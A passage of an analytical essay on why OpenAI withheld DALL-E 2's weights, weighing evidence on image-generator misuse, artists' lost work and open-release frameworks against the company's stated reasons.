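|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI removed violent and sexual images | Included sexual images and some images of child abuse | No |
| Testing | 23 outside researchers looked for flaws and harmful uses | Over 10,000 beta testers, with no reported search for sexual misuse | No |
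| Filters | On OpenAI's servers | On the user's computer | Yes |
| Users | Registered, and OpenAI could ban them | Anyone, including people OpenAI had banned | Mostly |
| Later changes | Only OpenAI could retrain the model | Anyone could retrain it and share the result | Yes |

The two models also differed in data and testing, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of releasing the weights. Stability AI could have filtered its data and tested the model for sexual misuse and still published the weights. It trained the model on part of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images, and used software to pick the most beautiful ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B in December 2023, and that its maintainers released a cleaned version only in August 2024.

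Stable Diffusion's training data seem to have mattered even for users who meant no harm. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) tested the model on 4,703 prompts from real users. The model produced inappropriate pictures even for some prompts that looked harmless.

The difference in users also makes the comparison harder to interpret. From August 2022, anyone who wanted to make abusive images could use Stable Diffusion, which had fewer obstacles than DALL-E 2. Some of them might otherwise have tried DALL-E 2, so a low rate of abuse on OpenAI's service may partly reflect the availability of an easier alternative.

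### Sexual images of real people

The fullest comparison of the two models' misuse is *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which Max Kamachee, Stephen Casper and five colleagues published in December 2025 and later revised. The paper is mainly about video but uses the image generators of 2022 as a precedent. The researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Models derived from Stable Diffusion 1, by contrast, became effective tools for this. People mostly targeted celebrities at first, and then new software built around the model made it easy to target private individuals too.

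For Stable Diffusion, the researchers relied on earlier academic studies and on reports from companies that monitor online abuse. One of these companies, ActiveFence, estimated that online discussions about making such images of private individuals grew by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Another, Graphika, counted over 24 million visitors in September 2023 to the websites of 34 services that make them. Neither figure shows which models were used, so the evidence linking the abuse to Stable Diffusion comes from the academic studies.

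The finding about DALL-E 2 is weaker because it rests on an absence of evidence. Only OpenAI could see what all its users made, and it published no violation rate for DALL-E 2 after May 2022. Other researchers also got some sexual content past the safeguards. Still, large-scale abuse would probably have left traces on the forums where people share such pictures, and those forums are full of images made with Stable Diffusion.

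The researchers did not look for non-consensual images themselves, for legal and ethical reasons. In their own measurements, they counted all sexual content and assumed that people who often use a model for sexual content also often use it for abuse. That assumption could fail for models that people use mainly for sexual cartoons. They also studied only English-language sites.

Casper and a co-author, Rui-Jie Yew, had already criticised the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, so they were not neutral on the subject. But another co-author, Stella Biderman, had welcomed the release in Stability AI's launch post on behalf of EleutherAI, a research group that supported the project. The paper blames a combination of open weights, sexual images in the training data and poor safeguards, and does not conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good.

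### Reports to the US child-protection centre

*Video Deepfake Abuse* also cites reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US tip line for child sexual exploitation. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These figures cover every kind of generative AI and several kinds of exploitation, including the use of chatbots for advice on grooming children.

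Many of the reports may not concern generated images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) explains that the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons. Amazon (2026) told a US senator that it had created its AI account to report material it found by scanning data for AI projects. That account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, which made up 46% of that year's total if Amazon ticked the box on all of them.

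The 2025 number is even harder to interpret. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 1.5 million reports, of which Amazon filed 1.1 million. After human review, Amazon found that 99.6% of the items it had flagged in its training data were false alarms. NCMEC classified just over 7,000 of the year's reports as users generating or possessing AI images of child abuse, and about 30,000 as attempts to generate them.

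The tip line is also a poor way to compare hosted and downloaded models. Companies can report what happens on their own servers, but no company monitors a copy of Stable Diffusion on someone's home computer. OpenAI filed about 75,000 reports marked as generative AI in the first half of 2025, according to press figures that Pfefferkorn cites. That was the second-highest number, after Amazon's, and it may reflect OpenAI's monitoring more than how often people abuse its models. NCMEC began counting only in January 2023, so there is no figure from before Stable Diffusion's release.

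AI-generated child sexual abuse material is still a substantial problem. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain found more AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Neither count shows how much of the harm came from Stable Diffusion.

### Whether OpenAI shares responsibility for its imitators

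Casper and colleagues thought OpenAI had protected DALL-E 2 well. In 2022 they knew of no clear case of anyone getting it to make particularly offensive pictures. But they objected that OpenAI had shown such a system was possible and published many details of how it worked, which helped others raise money and build versions with fewer protections. They therefore thought OpenAI shared responsibility for what people did with Stable Diffusion.

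OpenAI foresaw part of this. According to Vox, it wrote in its system card that the demonstration could lead others to invest more. Casper and colleagues complained that the card barely mentioned imitators, and they were right that it did not discuss what would happen if one of them published its weights. But the warning makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known.

The argument is weaker on where Stable Diffusion came from. Patrick Esser, of the start-up Runway, and Robin Rombach, of LMU Munich, led the work and built on latent diffusion, a method they had published with colleagues in 2021, before DALL-E 2 appeared. Latent diffusion compresses pictures into a smaller form, removes the noise there, and then expands the result into a full picture. This takes much less computing than removing noise from the pixels directly, as DALL-E 2 does, and is the main reason Stable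 Diffusion could run on home computers. In a discussion on Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* page, Runway called Stable Diffusion a continuation of that research and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. The model's licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), names Rombach and Esser in its copyright line.

OpenAI had some influence on Stable Diffusion. In its launch post, Stability AI credited "insights" from DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and its own developer Katherine Crowson. Casper and colleagues wrote that Stability AI had confirmed DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration. Stability AI also trained the model in the month or so before the August launch, when DALL-E 2 was already famous. The clearest technical influence came from CLIP, a model OpenAI had published openly, which was the basis for the software that chose training images for their beauty.

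DALL-E 2 therefore probably affected how soon Stable Diffusion appeared, and how much money and attention it attracted, more than whether someone would build it. Casper and colleagues claimed little more than that. They accepted that image generators capable of offensive content were "probably always inevitable", but argued that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare. One reader objected that someone else would have done the work if OpenAI had not, and that their post never estimated how many people would be harmed. The second objection was fair in 2022, when the best figure they could offer was a 2019 count of about 15,000 deepfakes online.

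A company that cared only about misuse, and expected its demonstration to prompt imitations, would have had good reason to delay the demonstration or publish less about the model's design. OpenAI went ahead, so it must also have had other motives, such as scientific credit, the wish to learn from users or the rivalry that Miles Brundage described to Vox. But it could have had any of these motives and still withheld the weights because of misuse.

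Casper and colleagues also claimed that publishing a model's training details cancels out every other limit on access. This is an overstatement, because someone who wants to harass a classmate does not have the cluster of 4,000 data-centre chips that Stability AI had. Withholding the weights kept DALL-E 2 itself away from such people, even though it could not stop a well-funded company from building something similar.

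### Publishing weights trained on filtered data

OpenAI could also have published weights trained on filtered data, as it had done with a small version of GLIDE. Stability AI did this in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2, which it trained on images from LAION-5B after removing adult content. Many users were angry. According to The Decoder, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, replied that users could add such content back by training the model further. He also said no critic had given a good reason to publish a model that had learned from both sexual images and pictures of children.

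*Video Deepfake Abuse* examined Civitai, a popular site where people share modified models and the pictures they make. The researchers searched for three sexual terms and counted the results for each generation of Stable Diffusion. They also counted the modified models tagged as sexual content.

| Generation | Sexual content in training data | Search results for sexual images | Modified models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
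|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed, probably included | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Much of the drop reflects how few people used Stable Diffusion 2 for anything. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models based on the first generation and about 930 based on the second. If the second had attracted sexual models at the same rate as the first, there would have been about 456 of them, but the researchers found 186. After adjusting for popularity, the fall associated with filtering was therefore about 60%, compared with more than 99% in the raw count.

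The smaller figure may understate the effect, because the filtering was one reason people avoided the model. Users complained online that it could not make sexual images, but also that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The researchers caution that changes in design or in users' tastes may have contributed. Stability AI did not say what data it used for SDXL, so the researchers infer from how people used it that the company had resumed including sexual images.

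OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2, so in that respect DALL-E 2 was more like Stable Diffusion 2 than Stable Diffusion 1. Releasing its weights would therefore probably have been less dangerous than the record of Stable Diffusion 1 suggests.

But releasing DALL-E 2 may have been riskier than the example of Stable Diffusion 2 suggests. When Stable Diffusion 2 came out, anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using the first version. In April 2022 nothing as good as DALL-E 2 was available to download, so people would have had much more reason to retrain it. DALL-E 2's training data also included pictures of people, which OpenAI had removed from the data for the public version of GLIDE. And filtering out sexual images does not prevent fake photographs of news events, another of OpenAI's stated fears.

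A hosted model also needs a developer that is willing to restrict it. In late December 2025 people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of others without consent. At the peak it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports, although outsiders could not download the model. Adding Grok gives an example of each combination of weights and restrictions:

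| | Developer restricted sexual content | Developer restricted it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights private | DALL-E 2: no evidence of large-scale abuse | Grok: large-scale abuse |
| Weights published | Stable Diffusion 2: little sexual use | Stable Diffusion 1: large-scale abuse |

The four cases use different measures of harm, so they cannot precisely separate the effect of a developer's restrictions from the effect of publishing the weights. In these cases, though, the restrictions predict the amount of abuse better than publication does. Publication still matters because it limits the developer's ability to correct a mistake. Stability AI could not recall the first version of its model, whereas xAI could still tighten Grok's rules.

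Publishing the weights also has benefits. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* page argues that researchers and public authorities can examine an open model directly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* recommends that, before publishing the weights, developers who want those benefits filter their data, test what happens when someone retrains the model for harmful uses, and monitor how people use a hosted version. By autumn 2022, OpenAI had filtered its data and spent months monitoring its users. It has never published a test of what people could do by retraining DALL-E 2, which would have been the natural next step if it wanted to release the model once it was safe enough.

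That omission fits a plan to keep selling the model. It also fits a judgement that no amount of filtering would make the risk of fake photographs of real people acceptable. The results from Stable Diffusion 2 came too late to influence the decision in April.

### OpenAI's decision after its rival's release

The release of Stable Diffusion's weights also weakened the misuse argument for withholding the DALL-E 2 weights, but not the commercial argument. OpenAI still withheld the weights, which is some evidence of a commercial motive.

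OpenAI kept the DALL-E 2 weights private after Stable Diffusion's were released. How much this tells us about its motives depends on whether a company worried about misuse would have done the same. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that safeguards are worthwhile even when a determined person can find an unsafe model elsewhere, because many people who make sexual images of others are teenagers with little technical skill who are deterred by small obstacles. It compares this to online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14% even though the pirated copies remained available. A company that reasoned this way would have kept its weights private even after a rival released its own.

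If a company concerned about revenue had a 90% chance of withholding the weights and one concerned about misuse had a 60% chance (both figures are invented), then withholding them would raise the odds of a revenue motive over a misuse motive by a factor of 1.5. If the argument about small obstacles raises the chance for the second company to 80%, the factor falls to about 1.1.

### From later harm to earlier motive

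The harm that followed Stable Diffusion's release supports OpenAI's warning that people would use image generators for sexual content and harassment. It therefore helps justify keeping DALL-E 2 on OpenAI's servers, at least until the company could show that a filtered version was safe to publish. It is much weaker evidence about the political disinformation that OpenAI also feared, which *Video Deepfake Abuse* did not measure.

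The misuse of Stable Diffusion is not evidence of why OpenAI withheld the DALL-E 2 weights. Stability AI would have released its model, and people would have misused it, whether OpenAI's executives were thinking only of revenue or only of safety in April 2022. The misuse could have been evidence of their motive if it had been unclear whether OpenAI foresaw the danger, but the system card had already shown that it did.

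## Evidence on artists' work and the labour concern

OpenAI warned in its system card that DALL-E 2 could displace the jobs of "designers, photographers, models, editors, and artists", but it did not give this risk as a reason for withholding the weights. The closest it came to giving a labour reason for any restriction was an ambiguous phrase about the preview in an essay by Altman.

### What OpenAI said about jobs

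OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared DALL-E 2 with Copilot in an essay on his own blog on launch day. Copilot helped programmers but was still far from writing a full program. DALL-E 2 could produce a "complete work", so he thought it might be an early example of AI's impact on labour markets. He expected AI to create many new jobs and improve others, but also to "make some jobs not very relevant".

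Altman then said that OpenAI was starting with a research launch to work out how to minimise the downsides and "to give people some time to adapt to the change". The change may have been the loss of illustration work, but he may have been thinking mainly of fake pictures, because he next said that the world already had Photoshop and knew that people could manipulate images. He also hoped for a product launch that summer, which would have given illustrators only a few months to adapt.

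Aditya Ramesh, first author of the DALL-E 2 paper, told TNW that many jobs would change, new ones would appear and "others may be eliminated". Alex Nichol, another OpenAI researcher, told Kahn that magazine cover designers and artists could use DALL-E 2 for finished works as well as for ideas. Andrew Mayne, OpenAI's science communicator, said in Marketing Brew's *How much should graphic designers worry about DALL-E 2?* that he hoped artists would use it to support their creative process. None of them suggested limiting access to protect anyone's work.

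OpenAI's leaders continued to hold this view. Altman said in 2023 that he was "not afraid" of AI changing jobs, but that society had to confront "the speed at which this is going to happen" (Fortune, 2023). Murati told an interviewer in 2024 that some jobs would be lost and some gained (Fortune, 2024). Altman's concern about speed makes it more plausible that he had jobs in mind when he wrote about time to adapt. That concern is a reason to introduce a model slowly, which OpenAI did with DALL-E 2 for less than six months.

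### The end of the commercial-use ban

During the preview, OpenAI's ban on commercial use gave illustrators some protection, because clients could not legitimately replace them with DALL-E 2. But Cosmopolitan still used the system for a magazine cover in June 2022, according to Marketing Brew. OpenAI may have made an exception for the magazine, but it was probably not trying to protect cover artists, since it mentioned magazine covers among the system's achievements when it lifted the ban on July 20.

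OpenAI's July announcement listed commercial projects that users planned: illustrations for children's books, art for newsletters, characters for games and storyboards for films. People pay illustrators to draw all of these. The announcement's safety section covered deception, harmful images, bias and monitoring, but not jobs. OpenAI also confirmed in a help page, copied on Hugging Face, that customers could use DALL-E for commercial purposes "including NFTs and freelancing".

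DALL-E 2's price did little to protect artists. The Decoder noted that many prompts would not produce a good picture, but at about 13 cents a prompt, even 30 attempts to get a usable book cover would have cost only about $4. OpenAI could have charged more for commercial use, but it set one price for everyone.

OpenAI and its partners took three measures for artists:

- **Subsidised access.** In July 2022 OpenAI invited artists who needed financial help to register their interest in cheaper access. This could help artists who wanted to use DALL-E 2, but not those who lost commissions to it.
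- **The Shutterstock agreement.** In October 2022 the stock-image company Shutterstock announced that it would offer DALL-E 2 to its customers and set up a fund to pay contributors whose work had helped to train the model. The fund compensated some artists for past work, while the new service competed with them for future sales.
- **Opt-outs.** In 2023, when it introduced DALL-E 3, OpenAI let artists ask it to leave their images out of the training data for future models. By then it had long since trained DALL-E 2.

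### Whether hosting protects artists

A publisher who needs a book cover does not care where the model runs. Suppose an illustrator would charge $500 (an invented figure) and DALL-E 2 could produce an acceptable cover for $4. The hosted service would save the publisher $496, and free weights would save at most another $4. The hosted service would also be easier for most clients, since they would need only a browser.

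An AI-generated image can displace an illustrator's work without being as good. C.J. Yeh, a professor of communication design, told Marketing Brew that most graphic design was "mundane work that doesn't need to be masterpieces". He expected AI to reduce the number of designers needed without replacing them all. A hosted service could have that effect just as well as released weights.

A labour concern therefore explains the ban on commercial use better than it explains why OpenAI withheld the weights. Still, a developer that hosts a model can limit the damage to artists by admitting customers slowly, raising the price, or refusing requests to imitate particular artists. People who have the weights can ignore these limits and can also train the model further on one artist's pictures until it reproduces that artist's style.

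OpenAI later used hosting in this way. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes software that checks prompts before the model generates an image, and DALL-E 3 refuses requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. OpenAI protected artists less with DALL-E 2. Captions published by Michigan Public in July 2022 show that the system accepted prompts for pictures in the styles of Picasso and Salvador Dalí. Both artists were dead, so these pictures did not threaten their livelihoods, but the content rules Joanne Jang described in the accompanying interview did not mention artists' styles.

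OpenAI could still have valued the option of adding such protections later, which would be a labour reason to keep the weights. But it largely lost the ability to protect artists through pricing in August 2022, when Stable Diffusion became free to download. After that, a higher price for DALL-E 2 would have sent many customers to the free model instead of back to illustrators.

### What happened to freelance artists

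Most of the research on artists' work uses a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how work changed for a group that AI affected strongly, then subtract the change for a group it affected less. The result is reliable only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI.

A 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, summarised in *AI and jobs* (2025), is the research most directly concerned with DALL-E 2. They used employment histories from the freelance marketplace Upwork to compare freelancers in the occupations most exposed to DALL-E 2 and Midjourney with those in less exposed occupations. Design and image freelancers lost jobs and income after these tools appeared. Highly rated freelancers suffered too, although not all of the results for this group were statistically significant.

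The study is some evidence that hosted services alone can harm artists, since DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were both hosted, though some of the lost work may have gone to people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites another study, by Demirci and colleagues, which found that freelance job posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Job posts measure client demand, not artists' earnings. An artist with regular clients might lose little income, while a newcomer who depended on public posts could lose much more.

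A 2023 study of Upwork seems to contradict these results. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), it found less demand for writing and coding but no such fall for image-based work. However, the study measured the effect of ChatGPT, which could not make pictures when it launched in November 2022. Any harm from DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion would already have begun by then, so the study provides little evidence about image generators.

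### The launch and leak of NovelAI

Two studies of anime-style art come closest to testing whether published weights matter. Both concern NovelAI, a subscription service that trained its own version of Stable Diffusion on anime pictures. NovelAI launched its image generator on October 3, 2022. Three days later, hackers released the model and its training code, so anyone could run the model for free.

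*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examined about 197,000 orders on a Chinese platform where people commission art. Language, payment and policy barriers had kept most people in China from using foreign image generators before the leak. The study compared orders for anime characters with orders for wallpaper, which the leaked model was not trained to make. It reported that the average price of anime art fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and total revenue by 56%.

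These percentages do not fit together, because a 64% lower price and 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. They do fit if they are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which add up instead of multiplying:

−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57, close to the reported 0.56

Converted into ordinary percentages, the figures would mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled, and revenue rose by about 75%. The market grew under either interpretation.

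The growth came mainly from cheap personal orders, while commercial orders stayed fairly stable. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, so newcomers using AI did not displace them. This is evidence against the simplest labour concern, that free weights quickly destroy artists' income. But the data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, and higher total revenue does not mean that every artist earned more. Wallpaper artists may also have been poor controls if other image generators were affecting their work.

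Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a less encouraging result on Pixiv, the largest site for sharing anime and manga art. They compared about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, who had all posted before NovelAI launched. Comics require characters to look the same from panel to panel, which NovelAI did poorly. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were.

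After the launch, illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, the control group. The gap was 14.3% among creators who usually linked to sites where they sold their work, and 9.4% among the others. Part of the larger gap arose because comic artists who sold work increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists.

Illustrators may have uploaded less because they feared that AI companies would train on their pictures. Kim and colleagues found evidence that competition also mattered. Viewers bookmarked illustrations less, and illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users cut their uploads more. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators switched to posting mainly AI pictures, so most of the new competition came from newcomers. The study does not measure income, and some artists may have moved their work elsewhere.

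The Pixiv results may differ from the Chinese results because the two markets work differently. On the commission platform, an artist could use AI to fill orders faster and still keep the customer. On Pixiv, established artists competed for attention with thousands of new users who posted about ten times as often as they did.

### Later evidence from 2025 and 2026

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace that began to accept AI-made images. The total number of images for sale soared and the number of human-made ones fell sharply, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business. Buyers benefited from more competition, better quality and greater variety. The fall in human-made images supports OpenAI's warning about displacement, but the benefits to buyers show why a company might still consider such a tool worth releasing.

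Art and illustration's share of job posts on Upwork was still falling in 2026. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that it was 1.10% in the first half of the year, down 0.14 percentage points, or about 11%, from a year earlier. Graphic design's share fell by only about 1%, while video and animation's grew by 16%.

These shares do not measure changes in the number of illustration jobs, and the report has no comparison group. OpenAI and Upwork, which wrote it together, both had an interest in how it described AI's effect on work. The report also reflects much newer models than DALL-E 2.

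Interviews suggest that artists can both benefit from AI and lose work to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI tools, and seven said that AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human freelancers. One designer said a logo that once took three to five days now took AI at most 15 minutes. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

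National statistics show less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares US artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024 by their exposure to language models, and reports little sign of lower earnings through 2023. That measure may miss illustrators whose main competition came from image generators. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) also cautions that wider economic shocks can make a fall in exposed occupations hard to attribute to AI.

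### Hosted services and published weights

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing weights. The table shows the forms of access available in the image-generator studies whose settings are clear enough to compare.

| Study | Event or period | How people could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou | Arrival of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney | Hosted services, with Stable Diffusion's weights available from August 2022 |
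| Zhang and colleagues | Leak of NovelAI in China | Mainly leaked weights, after very little access of any kind |
| Kim and colleagues | Launch of NovelAI | Hosted service and leaked weights in the same month |
| Goldberg and Lam | A marketplace's acceptance of AI images | Any image generator |

Zhang and colleagues show that weights can reach people a hosted service does not. This supports the idea that withholding weights slows adoption, but it does not show that slower adoption would have left Chinese artists better off.

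Data from Pixiv also suggest that publishing weights matters. By July 2025, Kim and colleagues had counted 359,701 posts tagged NovelAI and 10,577 tagged DALL-E. The tags cover only one style of art and do not measure lost work. But NovelAI could build a specialised tool that competes with anime illustrators because Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights. If OpenAI had published DALL-E 2's weights in April 2022, other companies could have adapted them to particular kinds of illustration months earlier. This is a better labour argument for withholding the weights than any OpenAI made, though nothing in the company's public statements suggests that it considered this argument.

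## Studies and later cases that assess developers' release reasons

Most research on release decisions is about whether restricting a model is wise, not whether the developer's stated reason is its real one. This research is useful for assessing the misuse argument for withholding DALL-E 2's weights, but it provides little evidence about OpenAI's motives. Later release decisions are more useful for judging motives, because in some of them OpenAI set a threshold beforehand, published test results or gave up sales.

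### The trend among large companies

Solaiman's 2023 paper, which supplied the scale of release levels, also traces how developers released prominent generative systems from 2018 to 2022. Developers usually released their systems openly until OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. After 2021 they built many more systems and kept many more of them closed. Solaiman found that large companies had moved towards closed release, while the most open systems came from smaller organisations founded to be open. Google and DeepMind most often kept their systems entirely closed, and OpenAI most often chose a level between fully closed and fully open.

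DALL-E 2 therefore fits a wider pattern, which weakens explanations that apply only to OpenAI. For example, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft gave it a reason to keep models private, but Google had no such deal and did not let the public use its image model Imagen at all.

The trend does not show why companies closed their models, because the most powerful models are usually both the riskiest and the most valuable, and large companies build most of them. Solaiman writes that powerful models may need more safeguards, but that the trend also reflects how many large companies can afford to build and keep such models. Developers may withhold the parts needed to copy a system, such as training code, because of concerns about competition, intellectual property or misuse.

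Size alone does not explain why OpenAI withheld the weights. DALL-E 2 had about 5.5 billion weights, and language models with fewer than 6 billion tended to be open. The comparison is rough, since Solaiman notes that there is no standard way to compare abilities across text and images. Even so, an image generator of that size was among the best in the world in April 2022, unlike a language model of that size.

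Solaiman also thinks personal values about openness strongly influence release decisions. If OpenAI's leaders already saw hosted access as the normal and responsible way to release a model, they may never have debated publishing DALL-E 2's weights.

### Comparing risks with benefits

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that before publishing a model, developers consider how people might misuse it and whether a safer method could provide the benefits of openness. The three benefits they examined were outside evaluation of the model, faster progress, and more widely shared control over AI.

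OpenAI provided some of the benefits of an open release without publishing DALL-E 2's weights. Outside researchers tested the system before launch, and the published design helped other developers. But because OpenAI hosted the model, it alone decided what people could generate, and its rules blocked harmless pictures as well as dangerous ones.

Seger and colleagues' case against openness does not clearly apply to DALL-E 2. They were concerned with extreme risks from future models, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and thought open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits for most AI development up to then. They mention DALL-E 2 only as an example of a model that combines language and images. Their most relevant argument, that a developer cannot undo an open release, also applies to an image generator.

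They also wrote that some large labs had restricted access "out of competitive concerns and worries about model misuse". They assumed both motives were real and did not try to measure either.

The NTIA, the US agency that OpenAI had advised in March 2024, published a report that July. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the open weights then available, and recommended that the government collect evidence and watch for new risks. The report was about government policy, so it did not examine why any developer had kept its weights private.

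### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that debates about open weights should focus on marginal risk, which can be written as a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people made 1,000 abusive images a month with existing tools in April 2022, and would have made 6,000 if OpenAI had released the DALL-E 2 weights. The marginal risk of releasing them would then be 5,000 images a month. Suppose also that by September, Stable Diffusion had raised the total to 50,000, and adding DALL-E 2 would have raised it to 51,000. The marginal risk would have fallen to 1,000 images a month, even though the total harm was 50 times as high as in April.

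Kapoor and colleagues divided the comparison into six steps. The table applies these steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. The entries combine the researchers' analysis of this threat with what outsiders now know about the two models, so they rely partly on hindsight.

| Step | DALL-E 2 in April 2022 | DALL-E 2 in September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals or online groups retrain the model to make sexual images of celebrities or people they know | The same |
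| 2. Existing risk | Photoshop and face-swapping tools. One Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | The same tools, and Stable Diffusion |
| 3. Existing defences | Social media platforms can remove images | The same, but Stable Diffusion users can switch off its filter |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Probably considerable, since nothing as good was free to download. People would first have had to restore what OpenAI had filtered out | Probably small, since Stable Diffusion had learned from sexual images and ran on home computers |
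| 5. Ease of new defences | Hard. OpenAI could not recall the weights, though websites could remove modified versions | Hard, but websites already needed these defences for Stable Diffusion |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | How easily people could retrain DALL-E 2, and how soon a rival would publish | How much more realistic DALL-E 2's pictures would be after retraining |

On this analysis, the misuse argument was reasonably strong in April and much weaker in September. Kapoor and colleagues' own conclusion supports the April assessment. They judged that open image generators posed considerable marginal risk for this kind of abuse, because once someone has retrained a model, people without expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. They based this largely on abuse that had already happened by 2024, whereas OpenAI had to predict it.

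The evidence is weaker for fake news photographs, which OpenAI also feared. Skilled forgers could already make them, so releasing DALL-E 2's weights would mainly have made them cheaper to produce and let more people make them. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The study on disinformation did not establish how much open models added to the existing risk. OpenAI's worry may still have been justified, but nobody, including OpenAI, had properly measured the added risk.

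The fairest baseline for judging the risk of publishing the weights is a hosted DALL-E 2, including the ways people got round its filters, because OpenAI was choosing between publishing the weights and hosting the model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe. If people can already abuse a poorly protected service, publishing the weights adds less risk.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh the risk against the benefits, show how developers and websites should coordinate, or cover "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has yet thought of. Joanne Jang used the same phrase in July 2022 when she explained OpenAI's caution, so the method does not cover one of OpenAI's better arguments for hosting DALL-E 2. That argument had also weakened by September, when OpenAI had watched people use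 DALL-E 2 for five months and could see what people did with Stable Diffusion.

Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or support open models, including Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla and EleutherAI. The paper still found a serious risk in the case most relevant to DALL-E 2, so its authors' interests do not seem to have decided the result.

The method can show whether a reason was sound on a given date, but not whether the developer believed it.

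### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies reveal about their models. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company on 100 questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from new questions and new companies, but OpenAI's score also fell, by 14 points. Among the six companies assessed in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025.

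Several of the 2025 questions are relevant to release decisions:

- Has the company disclosed the stages of the model's release?
- Has it disclosed its risk thresholds?
- Which outside groups evaluated the model before release?
- How often does the company enforce its usage rules?

The index does not cover DALL-E 2, for which OpenAI set no public threshold for releasing the weights.

A high score would not prove that a company was sincere, because Wan and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, not whether those disclosures explained their decisions. They suspect that large companies try to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to be highly transparent, so some disclosures may serve the company's image. Companies that publish their flagship models' weights are not always transparent about other things. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta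 and Alibaba averaged 30.

The index is still useful for questions about motive because a published threshold gives outsiders something to compare with the company's later conduct.

### GPT-4 and the two reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons, so the commercial explanation came from the company itself.

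The statement was candid but hard to test, because OpenAI did not explain whether competition or safety was the reason for each omission, or whether either would have been enough alone. Hardware details would help a rival more than a scammer, so competition seems the better explanation for leaving them out. But OpenAI may also have feared that rivals would use them to build powerful models carelessly, in which case leaving them out would also be a safety measure.

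OpenAI wrote that it planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. This could have become a form of outside review, but the report did not name the advisers or set a date. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, as saying in October 2023 that OpenAI had "clearly stated" that it would not be transparent.

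OpenAI admitted to a mixture of motives with GPT-4, within a year of launching DALL-E 2. That doesn't mean the same motives, in the same proportions, led it to withhold the DALL-E 2 weights.

### The gpt-oss models and the retraining test

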